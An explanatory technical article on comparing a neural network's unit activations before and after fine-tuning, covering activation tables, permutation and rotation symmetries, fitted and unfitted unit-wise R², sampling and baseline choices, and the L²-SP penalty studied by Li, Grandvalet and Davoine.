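# Measuring how fine-tuning changes a neural network, layer by layer and unit by unit

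## What is compared when a network is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning trains a neural network on a new task, starting from the weights it learned on an earlier one. The earlier stage, called pre-training, usually uses much more data. For example, a network might first learn to sort ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a thousand categories, and then learn to distinguish 120 breeds of dog using a hundred training pictures of each. When the new data set is small, fine-tuning tends to work better than training from scratch. The usual explanation is that pre-training has already produced detectors for features such as edges, textures and parts of objects that the network could not have learned from the small data set alone. Fine-tuning may keep those detectors or turn them into something else, and accuracy on the new task does not show which. To find out, one can run the same inputs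 through the network before and after fine-tuning and compare its internal activations.

The dog example comes from Li, Grandvalet and Davoine's *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018). Their procedure is typical for image classifiers. They replaced the last layer of a deep pre-trained network with a new one that had random weights and one output per breed, then trained the resulting network for 9,000 steps of 64 images each. Every layer except the new last one has an earlier version to compare it with.

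### Units, feature maps and the activation table

Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation on a given input. In a convolutional layer, the main kind in image networks, a unit is a channel. One small set of weights slides across the image and produces a value at every position, and the grid of these values is the channel's feature map. The networks trained on ImageNet in *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) have 96 channels in their first layer, each with a map of 55 by 55 values.

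Some units respond to things that people can name. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a network that had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and ski resorts. No training label marked an airplane as an object, yet unit 150 responded much more strongly to airplanes than to anything else. A simple threshold on its peak activation separated ImageNet's airplane pictures from its other pictures with 85.6% balanced accuracy. The pattern of inputs to which a unit responds is its role. A role need not have a name, and many do not. (Bau and colleagues also use the word for what the network loses when they switch a unit off, which is a different property and needs a different experiment.)

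The activation table records units' roles so that they can be compared. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, defines it as a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, so $N$ inputs and a layer of $D$ units give an $N \times D$ table. Each row holds the layer's response to one input. Each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs, which is as close as a finite sample comes to the unit's role. For a convolutional layer, every position in every image can have its own row, so the 55 by 55 maps contribute 3,025 rows per image and each channel still fills a single column.

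After fine-tuning, each layer has two such tables, one from the pre-trained network and one from the fine-tuned network. Both networks receive the same inputs in the same order, so the rows correspond, and row 17 is the same picture in both tables. It is much less obvious whether column 17 in one table corresponds to column 17 in the other.

### Weights, activations and behaviour

Training directly changes only the weights. The changed weights alter the activations, which in turn alter the network's outputs, or behaviour. These three changes need not be proportional.

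Weights are the easiest to compare, since one only has to subtract, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret. A weight that connects to a rarely active unit can change a lot with little effect, while small changes to many weights can add up. Behaviour is what people care about, but it is a property of the whole network. When Li, Grandvalet and Davoine put the original last layer back on their dog network and tested it on ImageNet again, accuracy had fallen by 14.1 points from 76.7%, so something in the earlier layers had clearly changed. The drop doesn't show where the change was, or whether the network had lost its old detectors or kept them in a form that the old last layer could no longer use.

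Activations lie between the two. They exist for every layer and unit and describe what the weights do to actual inputs. The three authors chose them for this reason, arguing that similarities between activations are easier to interpret than similarities between parameters and closer to the network's function. The drawback is that the result depends on the inputs. For example, a unit can look unchanged on photographs of dogs but quite different on photographs of kitchens.

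A difference in activations doesn't imply a difference in behaviour either. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the last layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks with the same outputs can also have very different activations. This is partly because a network can store the same function in different ways, which is also why we have to ask what counts as "the same unit" in two networks.

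### Why "the same unit" is a question

Take a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden ReLU units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2 .$$

It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Exchanging the two units gives the first a bias of −1 and the second a bias of 0, and also swaps the output weights, so that $y=-2h_1+h_2$.

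| Input | Unit 1, original | Unit 2, original | Unit 1, reordered | Unit 2, reordered | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The outputs agree on every input, including inputs other than 0 and 1, because only the numbering of the units has changed. But the old activations of unit 1 explain two thirds of the variance in its new ones, so someone who compares units by number will conclude that a third of what unit 1 does is new.

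The same exchange works in a layer of any width. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write it with a permutation matrix $P$, a matrix that only reorders. If layer $\ell$ has weights $W_\ell$ and biases $b_\ell$, the replacements

$$W'_\ell=PW_\ell,\qquad b'_\ell=Pb_\ell,\qquad W'_{\ell+1}=W_{\ell+1}P^{\top}$$

leave the network's function exactly as it was, because the nonlinear function treats each unit separately and the next layer undoes the reordering. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ orderings, and the orderings of different layers multiply. By the count in *Git Re-Basin*, a plain network with three layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ equivalent versions, and ResNet-50, a standard image network, has about $10^{55109}$. In a convolutional layer the freedom covers the channels but not the positions inside a filter, since shuffling those positions gives a different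 convolution, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out.

ReLU units can also be rescaled without changing the network's function. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. With $c=2$, unit 1 of the original example has the column 0, 2, 2, 4 instead of 0, 1, 1, 2, though its role is the same by any reasonable standard. A comparison based on plain distances would count this as a difference. Correlation ignores it, which is why *Convergent Learning* uses correlation. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this positive rescaling along with the corresponding freedoms of other architectures. For tanh, another common nonlinear function, the equivalent is flipping a unit's sign.

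A network with more units than it needs can be altered in further ways without changing its function. One can split a unit into two copies that divide its outgoing weights between them, or add a unit whose outgoing weights are zero. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove for networks with one hidden layer that a broad class of function-preserving changes affects the activations only by reordering, adding, duplicating and scaling columns. With such changes, they built networks that compute exactly the same function even though the similarities between inputs in one network's hidden layer are nearly uncorrelated with those in the other's. Fine-tuning normally adds no units, but a unit that already has almost no influence on the output can change its role completely while the network's function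 stays almost the same.

The problem is worse in transformers, the architecture of current language models. Their layers communicate through the residual stream, a running sum. Each layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, then adds its own result back. If we rotate the stream by replacing the vector $h$ with $hQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation matrix, and replace every reading matrix $W$ with $Q^{\top}W$, each layer still receives the same input, because $(hQ)(Q^{\top}W)=hW$. If the matrices that write to the stream are rotated to match, nothing outside the stream changes. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this for transformers that use RMSNorm, a normalisation step that divides the stream by its overall size, and shows how to convert the other common type into this form. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby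 and Olah, 2023) tested a random rotation on a model of 200 million parameters, modified so that no step in it depended on the choice of axes. The rotation changed the test loss by less than training with a different random seed would have. After such a rotation, each coordinate of the stream is a mixture of all the old ones, so the old coordinate 17 can't be found at any single position.

This freedom to rotate coordinates does not extend to hidden units with their own nonlinear function, because the ReLU of a mixture is not the mixture of the ReLUs. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that even the residual stream can be fully rotated only after one folds the normalisation step's separate gain for each coordinate into the neighbouring weights. If the gains are left in place, one can generally only reorder the coordinates and flip their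 signs.

Even if the architecture allows arbitrary axes, training may not produce them. Elhage and colleagues found that a few coordinates of trained models take extreme values, which would be very unlikely if the axes were arbitrary. They suspect the cause is Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) paired each unit of one language model with the most similar unit of another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but the correlation was higher with the models' own axes in all 12 pairs of models. So individual coordinates do carry some information of their own, though perhaps not much.

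### What the fine-tuned network inherits

How much this matters for fine-tuning depends on the networks' training history. Two networks trained separately start from different random weights, so chance determines which unit ends up with which role. The four networks in *Convergent Learning* share an architecture and a data set and reach nearly identical accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, but comparing their units by number would be meaningless. *Convergent Learning* therefore had to search for matching units. Many units had a close match, but for some in the first layer the best match had a correlation of only about 0.3.

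A fine-tuned network starts as a copy of the pre-trained network, so before the first training step their activation tables are identical, column by column, for every layer that is kept. Each step then changes the weights a little, and no step swaps two units. The weights of unit 17 after fine-tuning therefore developed from those of unit 17 before it. The unit's role may still change, since many small steps could turn a detector of fur into a detector of grass while another unit takes over detecting fur. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine state that comparing individual activations makes sense provided that the networks differ only slightly, so that few roles pass from one unit to another.

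There is now some direct evidence that fine-tuning preserves the numbering of coordinates in language models. Sweeney took pairs of related models and matched their residual-stream coordinates by activation, ignoring index. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematical descendant, 96.2% of coordinates matched the coordinate with the same index. For the version trained to follow instructions, 100% did. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its parent at every index, a sibling of that parent at 91.5% of them, and a separately pre-trained model of the previous generation at 0.2%. As a cruder check, Sweeney averaged the weights of two differently fine-tuned copies of a smaller Qwen model. The averaged model classified news articles with 91.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 27.0% when Sweeney first renumbered one copy's coordinates in a way that didn't change that copy's behaviour.

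Those results concern the stream. For neurons inside the layers, *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compares activation patterns before and after fine-tuning in three model families. It counts the edits needed to turn one pattern into the other and finds that the number is small throughout. None of these results shows that roles stay fixed in detail, because a coordinate can remain its own best match while its activations change considerably, and matching alone would not detect the change.

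### Four answers to what should be compared with what

The simplest method is to rely on the inherited numbering and compare each unit with itself before and after fine-tuning. The unit's R² measures how well its old activity explains its new activity. This gives one number per unit, which can be collected by layer, but the method fails on the reordered "exclusive or" network.

Someone who doubts that unit numbers still correspond after fine-tuning can instead compare each unit with its best match anywhere in the layer. On the reordered network, this matches every unit perfectly. But the method needs a rule for pairing units and a way to handle units with no good match.

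Others doubt that single units are the right objects to compare. If several units jointly represent something, and could have divided it among themselves differently, then the comparison should cover the whole layer and use a score that does not depend on which unit is which. For example, the score can measure whether inputs that produced similar rows in the old table still produce similar rows in the new one. Reordering the columns does not change this score, and neither does rotating them if the similarity measure is suitable.

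The remaining answer is that a layer's meaningful parts are learned features rather than units. A feature is a direction in the space of activations and may run across many units. Researchers extract features with a further model, such as a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each row of the table as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines "unit" broadly enough to include neurons, channels, directions and autoencoder features, because each assigns a single number to every input. The columns of an activation table can therefore be features instead of neurons, but researchers must then work out again which column of the new table corresponds to which column of the old.

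## How R² is calculated for each unit

Unit-wise R² is the share of the variance of a unit's fine-tuned activations that the same unit's pre-trained activations explain. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine computed it for ResNet-101, a 101-layer image network, and drew the results as one boxplot per layer, but they describe the calculation only in outline. A fuller procedure for a closely related measure comes from Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units*. They trained a network to label words in news text and then fine-tuned it on social media posts. They report a correlation rather than an R², but the steps are nearly the same:

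1. Choose a set of inputs and prepare each one identically for both networks.
2. Run the inputs through the pre-trained network and record the activation of unit $i$ on each. Call this column $x$.
3. Run the same inputs, in the same order, through the fine-tuned network and record unit $i$ again. Call this column $y$.
4. Compute R² from $x$ and $y$.
5. Repeat for every unit in the layer, and for every layer.
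6. Draw one boxplot per layer. The box covers the middle half of the units' R² values, a line inside it marks the median, and the whiskers and dots show the rest.

Both networks need to receive identically prepared pictures. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine train on randomly blurred, mirrored and cropped pictures. If the two networks received different random crops of the same picture, R² would fall even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Calculating R² takes little memory because the activation tables don't need to be stored. A row count and running sums of $x$, $y$, $x^2$, $y^2$ and $xy$ are enough for each unit.

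Step 4 uses a single predictor, the unit's own activation before fine-tuning. Using all the units from before fine-tuning as predictors is also possible, but the resulting R² measures how much the whole layer has preserved rather than the individual unit.

### With and without a fitted line

R² has two common definitions, and they disagree about what counts as a change. Both compare the errors of a prediction with the spread of the new activations around their mean $\bar y$. In the fitted version, the prediction is the straight line $a+bx$ that makes the squared errors as small as possible:

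$$R^2_{\text{fitted}}=1-\frac{\sum(y-a-bx)^2}{\sum(y-\bar y)^2}=r^2,\qquad r=\frac{\sum(x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum(x-\bar x)^2\,\sum(y-\bar y)^2}} .$$

Here $r$ is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, so the fitted R² lies between 0 and 1. In the unfitted version, the prediction is simply the old activation:

$$R^2_{\text{unfitted}}=1-\frac{\sum(y-x)^2}{\sum(y-\bar y)^2} .$$

This version also has a maximum of 1 but no minimum. It is 0 when the old activations predict the new ones only as well as always guessing $\bar y$ would, and negative when they predict them worse.

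A unit therefore counts as unchanged under the unfitted version only if it gives the same value as before on every input. Under the fitted version, it still counts as unchanged if its scale, baseline or sign has changed, as long as the new values lie on a straight line when plotted against the old ones. The table shows a unit whose activations on five inputs were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 before fine-tuning.

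| New activations | What happened | Fitted R² | Unfitted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Doubled, then raised by 1 | 1 | −0.375 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | Reversed | 1 | −3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 | Lost its strongest response | 0.06 | −1.35 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | Kept only its strongest response | 0.50 | −0.09 |

In the second row, the line $y=1+2x$ passes through every point, so the fitted R² is 1. The differences between new and old values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their squares add up to 55. The new values have a mean of 5, and their squared deviations from it add up to 40. The unfitted R² is therefore $1-55/40=-0.375$.

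The fourth row is perhaps more surprising, because the unit gives exactly its old value on four of the five inputs, yet its R² is low. The sum of products in the numerator of $r$ is 2, and the squared deviations add up to 10 for the old values and 6.8 for the new, so $r^2=2^2/(10\times6.8)\approx0.06$. The unit in the last row has lost three responses instead of one and still scores 0.50. Strong responses dominate R² because it is calculated from squared deviations, not from the number of inputs on which the unit's value is unchanged.

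The two versions are linked by an identity. With $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ for the standard deviations of the old and new activations,

$$R^2_{\text{unfitted}}=r^2-\left(\frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_y}-r\right)^2-\left(\frac{\bar y-\bar x}{\sigma_y}\right)^2 .$$

The first subtracted term penalizes a change of scale, and the second penalizes a shift of the mean. In the second row of the table they are 0.25 and 1.125, so the shift causes most of the drop from the fitted R² to the unfitted R². The identity also shows that the unfitted R² can never exceed the fitted one.

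If we want to know whether a unit still responds to the same pattern of inputs, the fitted version is the natural choice, because a later layer can undo a change of scale by adjusting its weights and a shift by adjusting its biases, though it may not have done so. If we want to know whether the old later layers could still use the unit as it is, a doubled activation matters, so the unfitted version is closer to what we want.

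The fitted version doesn't detect reversals, as the third row shows. It can score a unit highly even though the unit used to be most active on fur and is now most active on everything except fur, which is hardly keeping its role. Reporting $r$ alongside its square is an easy way to catch this. Meftah and colleagues report $r$ itself, which they call the unit's "charge". Their units are in an LSTM, a type of layer that reads a sentence word by word and produces both negative and positive activations.

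Li, Grandvalet and Davoine do not say which version of R² they used, and neither their 2018 paper nor the later journal article gives a formula. They describe their numbers as coefficients of determination of the new activations "with respect to" the old ones, which suggests an ordinary regression, and so the fitted version, but doesn't confirm it. The choice makes little difference for high values. A unit with an R² of 0.6, roughly what they found in the deepest layers with their preferred penalty, has a correlation of at least 0.77 in absolute value under either definition. Low values are harder to interpret, because a unit that kept its role and only changed its scale could have a low unfitted R².

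### What counts as one sample

One way to turn a convolutional channel's feature maps into rows is to give every position its own row, as *Convergent Learning* does. The number of rows then depends heavily on the layer. In that study's networks, the maps shrink from 55 by 55 in the first layer to 27 by 27 in the second and 13 by 13 in the third through fifth. A thousand images therefore give about three million rows in the first layer, 169,000 in the fifth and only 1,000 in the fully connected layers, where a unit has a single activation per image.

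The alternative is to average each map and keep one number per image. If a channel detects eyes and its peak response moves one position to the left after fine-tuning, the old map predicts the new one poorly position by position, but the averages may be identical. Averaging can also hide a change, since a channel could start responding to a different part of a dog in the image and keep the same average. For the last block of a ResNet, averages are reasonable because the network itself averages each map before classification. For earlier layers, R² should probably include every position, because the next convolution depends on position. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine don't specify this choice either.

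Neighbouring positions are not independent samples, because their filters cover overlapping patches of the image. As a result, 3,025 rows from one image carry far less information than 3,025 rows from different images. This does not necessarily raise or lower R², but it makes the estimate much less certain than it would be with the same number of independent rows. Resampling whole images and recalculating R² each time gives an error bar that accounts for this dependence. Taking one random position per image also avoids the problem, but it discards most of the data.

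For language models, a row is usually a word or a token, the short piece of text that a model processes as one item. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, correlated neurons across separately trained language models on about 10 million tokens. Their models split text differently, so they first had to average activations over stretches of text that started and ended at token boundaries in both models. For image models with different grids, they resampled the maps to a common size. A fine-tuned network normally keeps the pre-trained network's grid or tokens, so the rows of the two networks already correspond.

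### Old-task inputs or new-task inputs

A unit's R² depends on the inputs used to calculate it. With pictures from the old task, it measures how well the unit has kept its previous responses. With pictures from the new task, it measures how much of the unit's current behavior was already present before fine-tuning. Meftah and colleagues used validation data (examples set aside from training) from the new domain. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine don't say which pictures they used.

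Unit 169, which Meftah and colleagues examined, shows why the choice of text matters when computing R². Before fine-tuning, it responded to proper nouns such as "George" and "Washington". During fine-tuning on tweets, it responded to capitalised words in general, including "Man" and "Father". In news text, usually only proper nouns start with a capital inside a sentence, so a detector of names and a detector of capitals behave almost identically there. An R² computed on news could therefore be close to 1 even if the unit had changed from detecting names to detecting capitals, a change that can be seen on tweets.

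R² also depends on how varied the inputs are. Suppose fine-tuning adds random variation with a variance of 1 to a unit's activations. On a varied set of photographs, where the old activations have a variance of 9, R² is $9/(9+1)=0.9$. On photographs of dogs alone, the old activations might have a variance of only 1, which would lower R² to 0.5 even though fine-tuning changed the unit in the same way. R² would be lower still for an airplane detector, because its old activations would barely vary across photographs of dogs. It seems best to report R² on both the old task and the new one, using pictures that neither network has trained on. That last condition is easy to overlook with Stanford Dogs, the collection Li, Grandvalet and Davoine used, because its pictures come from ImageNet.

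### Silent units, rare responses and extreme values

Some units never respond to any of the chosen inputs. If the new activations are constant, the denominator of both formulas is zero and R² is undefined. If only the old activations are constant, the correlation is undefined, while the unfitted R² exists but cannot be above 0. Some statistical software replaces undefined values with 0 or 1 without much warning. Dropping a unit that fine-tuning has silenced makes the layer look more stable than it is, because such a unit has changed about as much as a unit can. The simplest remedy is to leave all these units out of the boxplot but state how many fell silent, how many became active and how many were silent throughout.

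Units that respond rarely do have an R², but it depends on very few inputs. Suppose a unit is either on or off, and each network switches it on for 10 of 10,000 inputs. If 8 of those 10 inputs are the same before and after fine-tuning, the fitted R² is 0.64. If 6 are the same, it is 0.36. A difference of two inputs changes R² by 0.28, while the thousands of inputs for which the unit is off hardly affect it.

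*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses a similar problem in comparing neurons' real activations with predicted ones. Some neurons respond only to image tokens, so the study scores them on those tokens alone, since a correlation over text tokens would be meaningless. For fine-tuning, one would want to keep the inputs on which either version of the unit responds, because keeping only those that activated the old version would miss new responses.

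Extreme values can also make a unit look more stable than it is. For example, a unit's activations on five inputs might be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100 before fine-tuning and 3, 2, 1, 0 and 100 after. The order of the first four inputs has reversed, yet the fitted R² is 0.997 because the shared value of 100 outweighs the others. A rank correlation, which replaces each value with its position in the sorted list, is exactly 0 here. A large gap between the two measures is a good reason to plot the unit's old activations against its new ones.

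Some evidence suggests that the plain correlation is adequate for ordinary image networks. *Convergent Learning* repeated its matching of units with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, whether or not their relation is linear. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. However, this test compared separately trained networks, and it is stronger evidence about strongly related units than about units whose relation is doubtful.

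### From units to a layer

A boxplot shows the median and the spread, which is safer than giving the mean alone, especially for the unfitted R². That score has no lower limit, so a single unit can greatly lower the mean. If 99 units score 0.9 and one scores −50, the mean is 0.39 and the median is still 0.9. But the median would also barely move if a tenth of the units in a layer took on entirely new roles, and those units may be the ones that matter for the new task. The lower end of the boxplot therefore deserves as much attention as the median.

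### What to compare the number with

An R² of 0.6 means little until we know what unrelated activations would score and how much two fine-tuning runs differ from each other.

Randomly reordering the rows of $y$ while keeping $x$ fixed, then recalculating R², shows what score to expect from unrelated activations. With $n$ rows, the fitted R² averages $1/(n-1)$ after shuffling, which is negligible for thousands of independent rows but 0.25 for the five rows in the table above. The unit that lost its strongest response scored 0.06, below this chance average. The unfitted R² instead averages −1 when the old and new activations are unrelated but have the same mean and variance.

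Dravid and colleagues used such a shuffle to test their search for neurons that are each other's closest match in two models. With the inputs misaligned, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, and the number no longer grew systematically with model size. They shuffled individual positions, but for a fine-tuned convolutional network it would be better to shuffle whole images and leave each map intact. Channels often respond in a characteristic way at the image border, whatever the image shows, and this alone can make two maps correlate. Shuffling positions removes that effect, so the baseline comes out too low.

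One can also shuffle the units, comparing unit 17 before fine-tuning with some other unit after it. Meftah and colleagues already calculate these correlations in a matrix that compares every unit after fine-tuning with every unit before it. For a layer of 200 units, the matrix has 200 diagonal entries, which compare each unit with itself, and 39,800 other entries. If the other entries are nearly as high as the diagonal ones, the layer's units all carry much the same signal, and a high R² doesn't show that each unit has kept its own role.

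*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses a stricter baseline. For each neuron in one model, it finds the highest correlation with any neuron in another, then repeats the search after applying an approximate random rotation to the second model's neurons. The first correlation minus the second is the neuron's "excess correlation". In one medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess above 0.5, a threshold the paper calls unprincipled. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applies the same threshold at three stages of training. A same-index comparison involves no search for the best match, but a similar baseline can come from applying the same random rotation to both the old and the new table. If the rotated coordinates have as high an R² as the real units, the layer has stayed similar as a whole and its individual units are not special.

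The baseline most often worth including is a second fine-tuning run that uses the same pre-trained network and data but a different random seed. The seed changes the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the new last layer. R² between the two fine-tuned networks then shows how much of the change the new task produces consistently and how much depends on the random seed.

Suppose two fine-tuning runs each add something to a unit's old activations that is uncorrelated with them, and the fitted R² between old and new activations is 0.6 in both runs. The R² between the two runs' new activations is then 1 if the runs make exactly the same change, and $0.6^2=0.36$ if their changes are uncorrelated. A value near 1 would suggest that the task has given the unit a somewhat different role, while a value near 0.36 would suggest that the unit has merely drifted. Li, Grandvalet and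 Davoine could have run this test, because they repeated each fine-tuning five times, varying only the randomness of training and of the last layer's starting weights. Five runs give ten pairs to compare, but they report only how much accuracy varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points on the dog dataset.

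## The view that units keep their roles

A same-index comparison assumes that unit 17 after fine-tuning is still the natural counterpart of unit 17 before it. The main argument for this assumption is that training takes small steps that tend to lower the loss, the measure of error it minimises. Two units could swap roles only if their weights changed a lot, and swapping would not lower the loss.

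### What it would take for two units to trade places

The two units of the "exclusive or" network have biases of 0 and −1 and output weights of 1 and −2. Suppose training swapped the two units' values by moving all four numbers in a straight line. Halfway there, both units would have a bias of −0.5 and an output weight of −0.5, so they would compute the same thing. The network would output 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 on its four inputs instead of 0, 1, 1 and 0. Its mean squared error would be 1.69, while a network that always output 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss, so it would not take this route.

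A network has a detour if it contains a spare unit, meaning one whose output weight is zero. The spare unit's incoming weights can change without affecting the network's output, so it could become a copy of unit 1. The output weight could then shift gradually from unit 1 to the copy, again without changing the network's output, leaving unit 1 as the new spare. Large networks probably have many detours like this. But the loss is constant along them, so only the randomness of training could move a network along one.

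This argument applies only to exchanges of roles that don't lower the loss on the new task. When a change of role does lower that loss, training can make that change directly. How often this happens is an empirical question.

Some of the evidence comes from the loss landscape, in which every possible setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. If we fine-tune two copies of a pre-trained network separately, they tend to end up close together in the same basin, with similar activations, and the loss stays low on the straight line between them. Between two networks trained from random weights, the line crosses a barrier of high loss. Each point on the line is a weighted average of the two networks. If many units had swapped roles in one copy but not in the other, the average would blend detectors of unrelated things, as at the halfway point in the "exclusive or" example.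 Sweeney's average of two fine-tuned Qwen models is a point on such a line, and it still classified news articles well.

The barrier also appears between networks that started from the same random weights, which counts against the simplest version of the argument. Those networks also inherited a common numbering, and no training step swapped their units, so a shared numbering at the start is evidently not enough. The weights must also stay fairly close to where they began, as they usually do after pre-training. The assumption is therefore presumably safer for a short fine-tuning run on related data than for a long one with large steps on very different data. Even a low-loss line doesn't rule out that a few units traded roles, or that a change of role happened in both copies.

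### A penalty for leaving the starting point

One can also keep the weights close to their old values on purpose. Fine-tuning usually adds a penalty to the loss so that the network does not fit its small data set too closely. In 2018, Li and colleagues compared the standard penalty, called L² or weight decay, with an alternative called L²-SP, where SP stands for "starting point":

$$\Omega_{L^2}(w)=\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad \Omega_{L^2\text{-SP}}(w)=\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w_S-w_S^0\rVert^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert w_{\bar S}\rVert^2 .$$

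Here $w_S$ stands for the weights that the network keeps from pre-training, $w_S^0$ for their pre-trained values, and $w_{\bar S}$ for the weights of the new last layer, which have no pre-trained values. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. L²-SP pulls the kept weights towards their pre-trained values, instead of pulling every weight towards zero as plain L² does.

In the "exclusive or" network, the squares of all weights and biases add up to 10 both before and after the reordering, so the plain L² penalty is $5\alpha$ for both versions. The L²-SP penalty is zero for the original network and $10\alpha$ for the reordered one. L²-SP therefore discourages units from trading places, whereas plain L² does not depend on their order.

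Li and colleagues also give a rough theoretical picture of where the weights end up. Suppose that near its minimum $w^*$ the loss on the new task is a simple bowl, and that $\lambda$ is the curvature of the bowl in some direction, so that a large $\lambda$ means that the new task is sensitive to changes in that direction. The weights then settle at

$$\tilde w_{L^2}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha}\,w^*,\qquad \tilde w_{L^2\text{-SP}}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha}\,w^*+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda+\alpha}\,w^0 .$$

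In a direction with $\lambda=9\alpha$, L²-SP gives a mixture of 90% new optimum and 10% old value. With $\lambda=\alpha/9$, the proportions are reversed. Plain L² has no old value in the mixture, so in the second direction it shrinks the weights to a tenth of $w^*$. Where the new task's loss barely depends on the weights, L²-SP therefore keeps most of what pre-training learned, while plain L² shrinks it toward zero. Real networks don't have a simple quadratic loss, and training stops before it reaches the minimum, so this is only a rough guide to what one might expect.

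The experiments support this view. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-101 on four data sets, then put the original last layer back to measure how much accuracy the network had lost on its old task. For indoor scenes, the old task was to recognise the 365 kinds of place in the Places collection, and the pre-trained network's accuracy was 54.7%. For the other data sets, the old task was ImageNet, and the accuracy was 76.7%.

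| New task | New accuracy, L² | New accuracy, L²-SP | Loss on old task, L² | Loss on old task, L²-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 types of indoor scene | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 points | 5.3 points |
| 120 dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 points | 4.7 points |
| 257 object classes, 30 pictures each | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 257 object classes, 60 pictures each | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 points | 3.6 points |

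L²-SP did better on both measures in every row, although one might expect a network held near its old weights to learn the new task less well.

Li and colleagues then compared activations for the dog breeds. They drew boxplots of unit-wise R² for the first layer and for the outputs of some later three-layer blocks. With L²-SP, R² was very close to 1 in the first layers and fell smoothly to around 0.6 in the deepest. With plain L², changes were already visible in the first layers, and R² fell to what they call "quite low values". A variant of L²-SP that protects each weight according to its importance for the old task gave much the same results as L²-SP.

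Li and colleagues compared individual activations on the condition that the networks differ only slightly, "so that few roles are switched between units or feature maps". They take the high R² values as a sign that roles had changed little. High values are evidence for this condition even though the comparison assumes it, because if the old activations of unit 17 explain most of the variance in its new ones, the unit still responds to much the same inputs, whatever the other units do. A low R² is ambiguous, because the unit's old role may have disappeared or moved to another unit. The boxplots therefore support the condition for L²-SP but not for plain L².

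The accuracy figures help explain the second case. The original ImageNet layer identifies the final units by number, so if a unit used to respond to fur, the layer still treats its output as evidence of fur. If most of the final units had traded places, accuracy would have dropped to around 0.1%, the level of guessing among a thousand categories. After fine-tuning with plain L² on dogs, it was still 62.6%, so most units did not trade places even there. The low R² values probably reflect units whose responses changed in place, perhaps along with some trades. The last layer adds up evidence from many units, so it can stay accurate even when each of them changes a good deal.

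The architecture also helps units keep their roles. Each block of a ResNet adds its result to its own input, channel by channel, so channel 17 of the output contains channel 17 of the input. Within one stage of the network, a role could move to a different channel only if all the blocks in that stage changed together. One would therefore expect channels to keep their roles at the block outputs, where Li and colleagues measured R².

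L²-SP holds the weights near their old values, so high R² under L²-SP is weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such penalty, than it may seem. The task also made it easier for units to keep their roles, since a network that had learned to classify ImageNet already needed good detectors of fur, ears and snouts. Li and colleagues found that L²-SP was also more accurate than plain L² when the old and new tasks were less alike, for example from Places to dogs, but their boxplots cover only the transfer from ImageNet to dogs.

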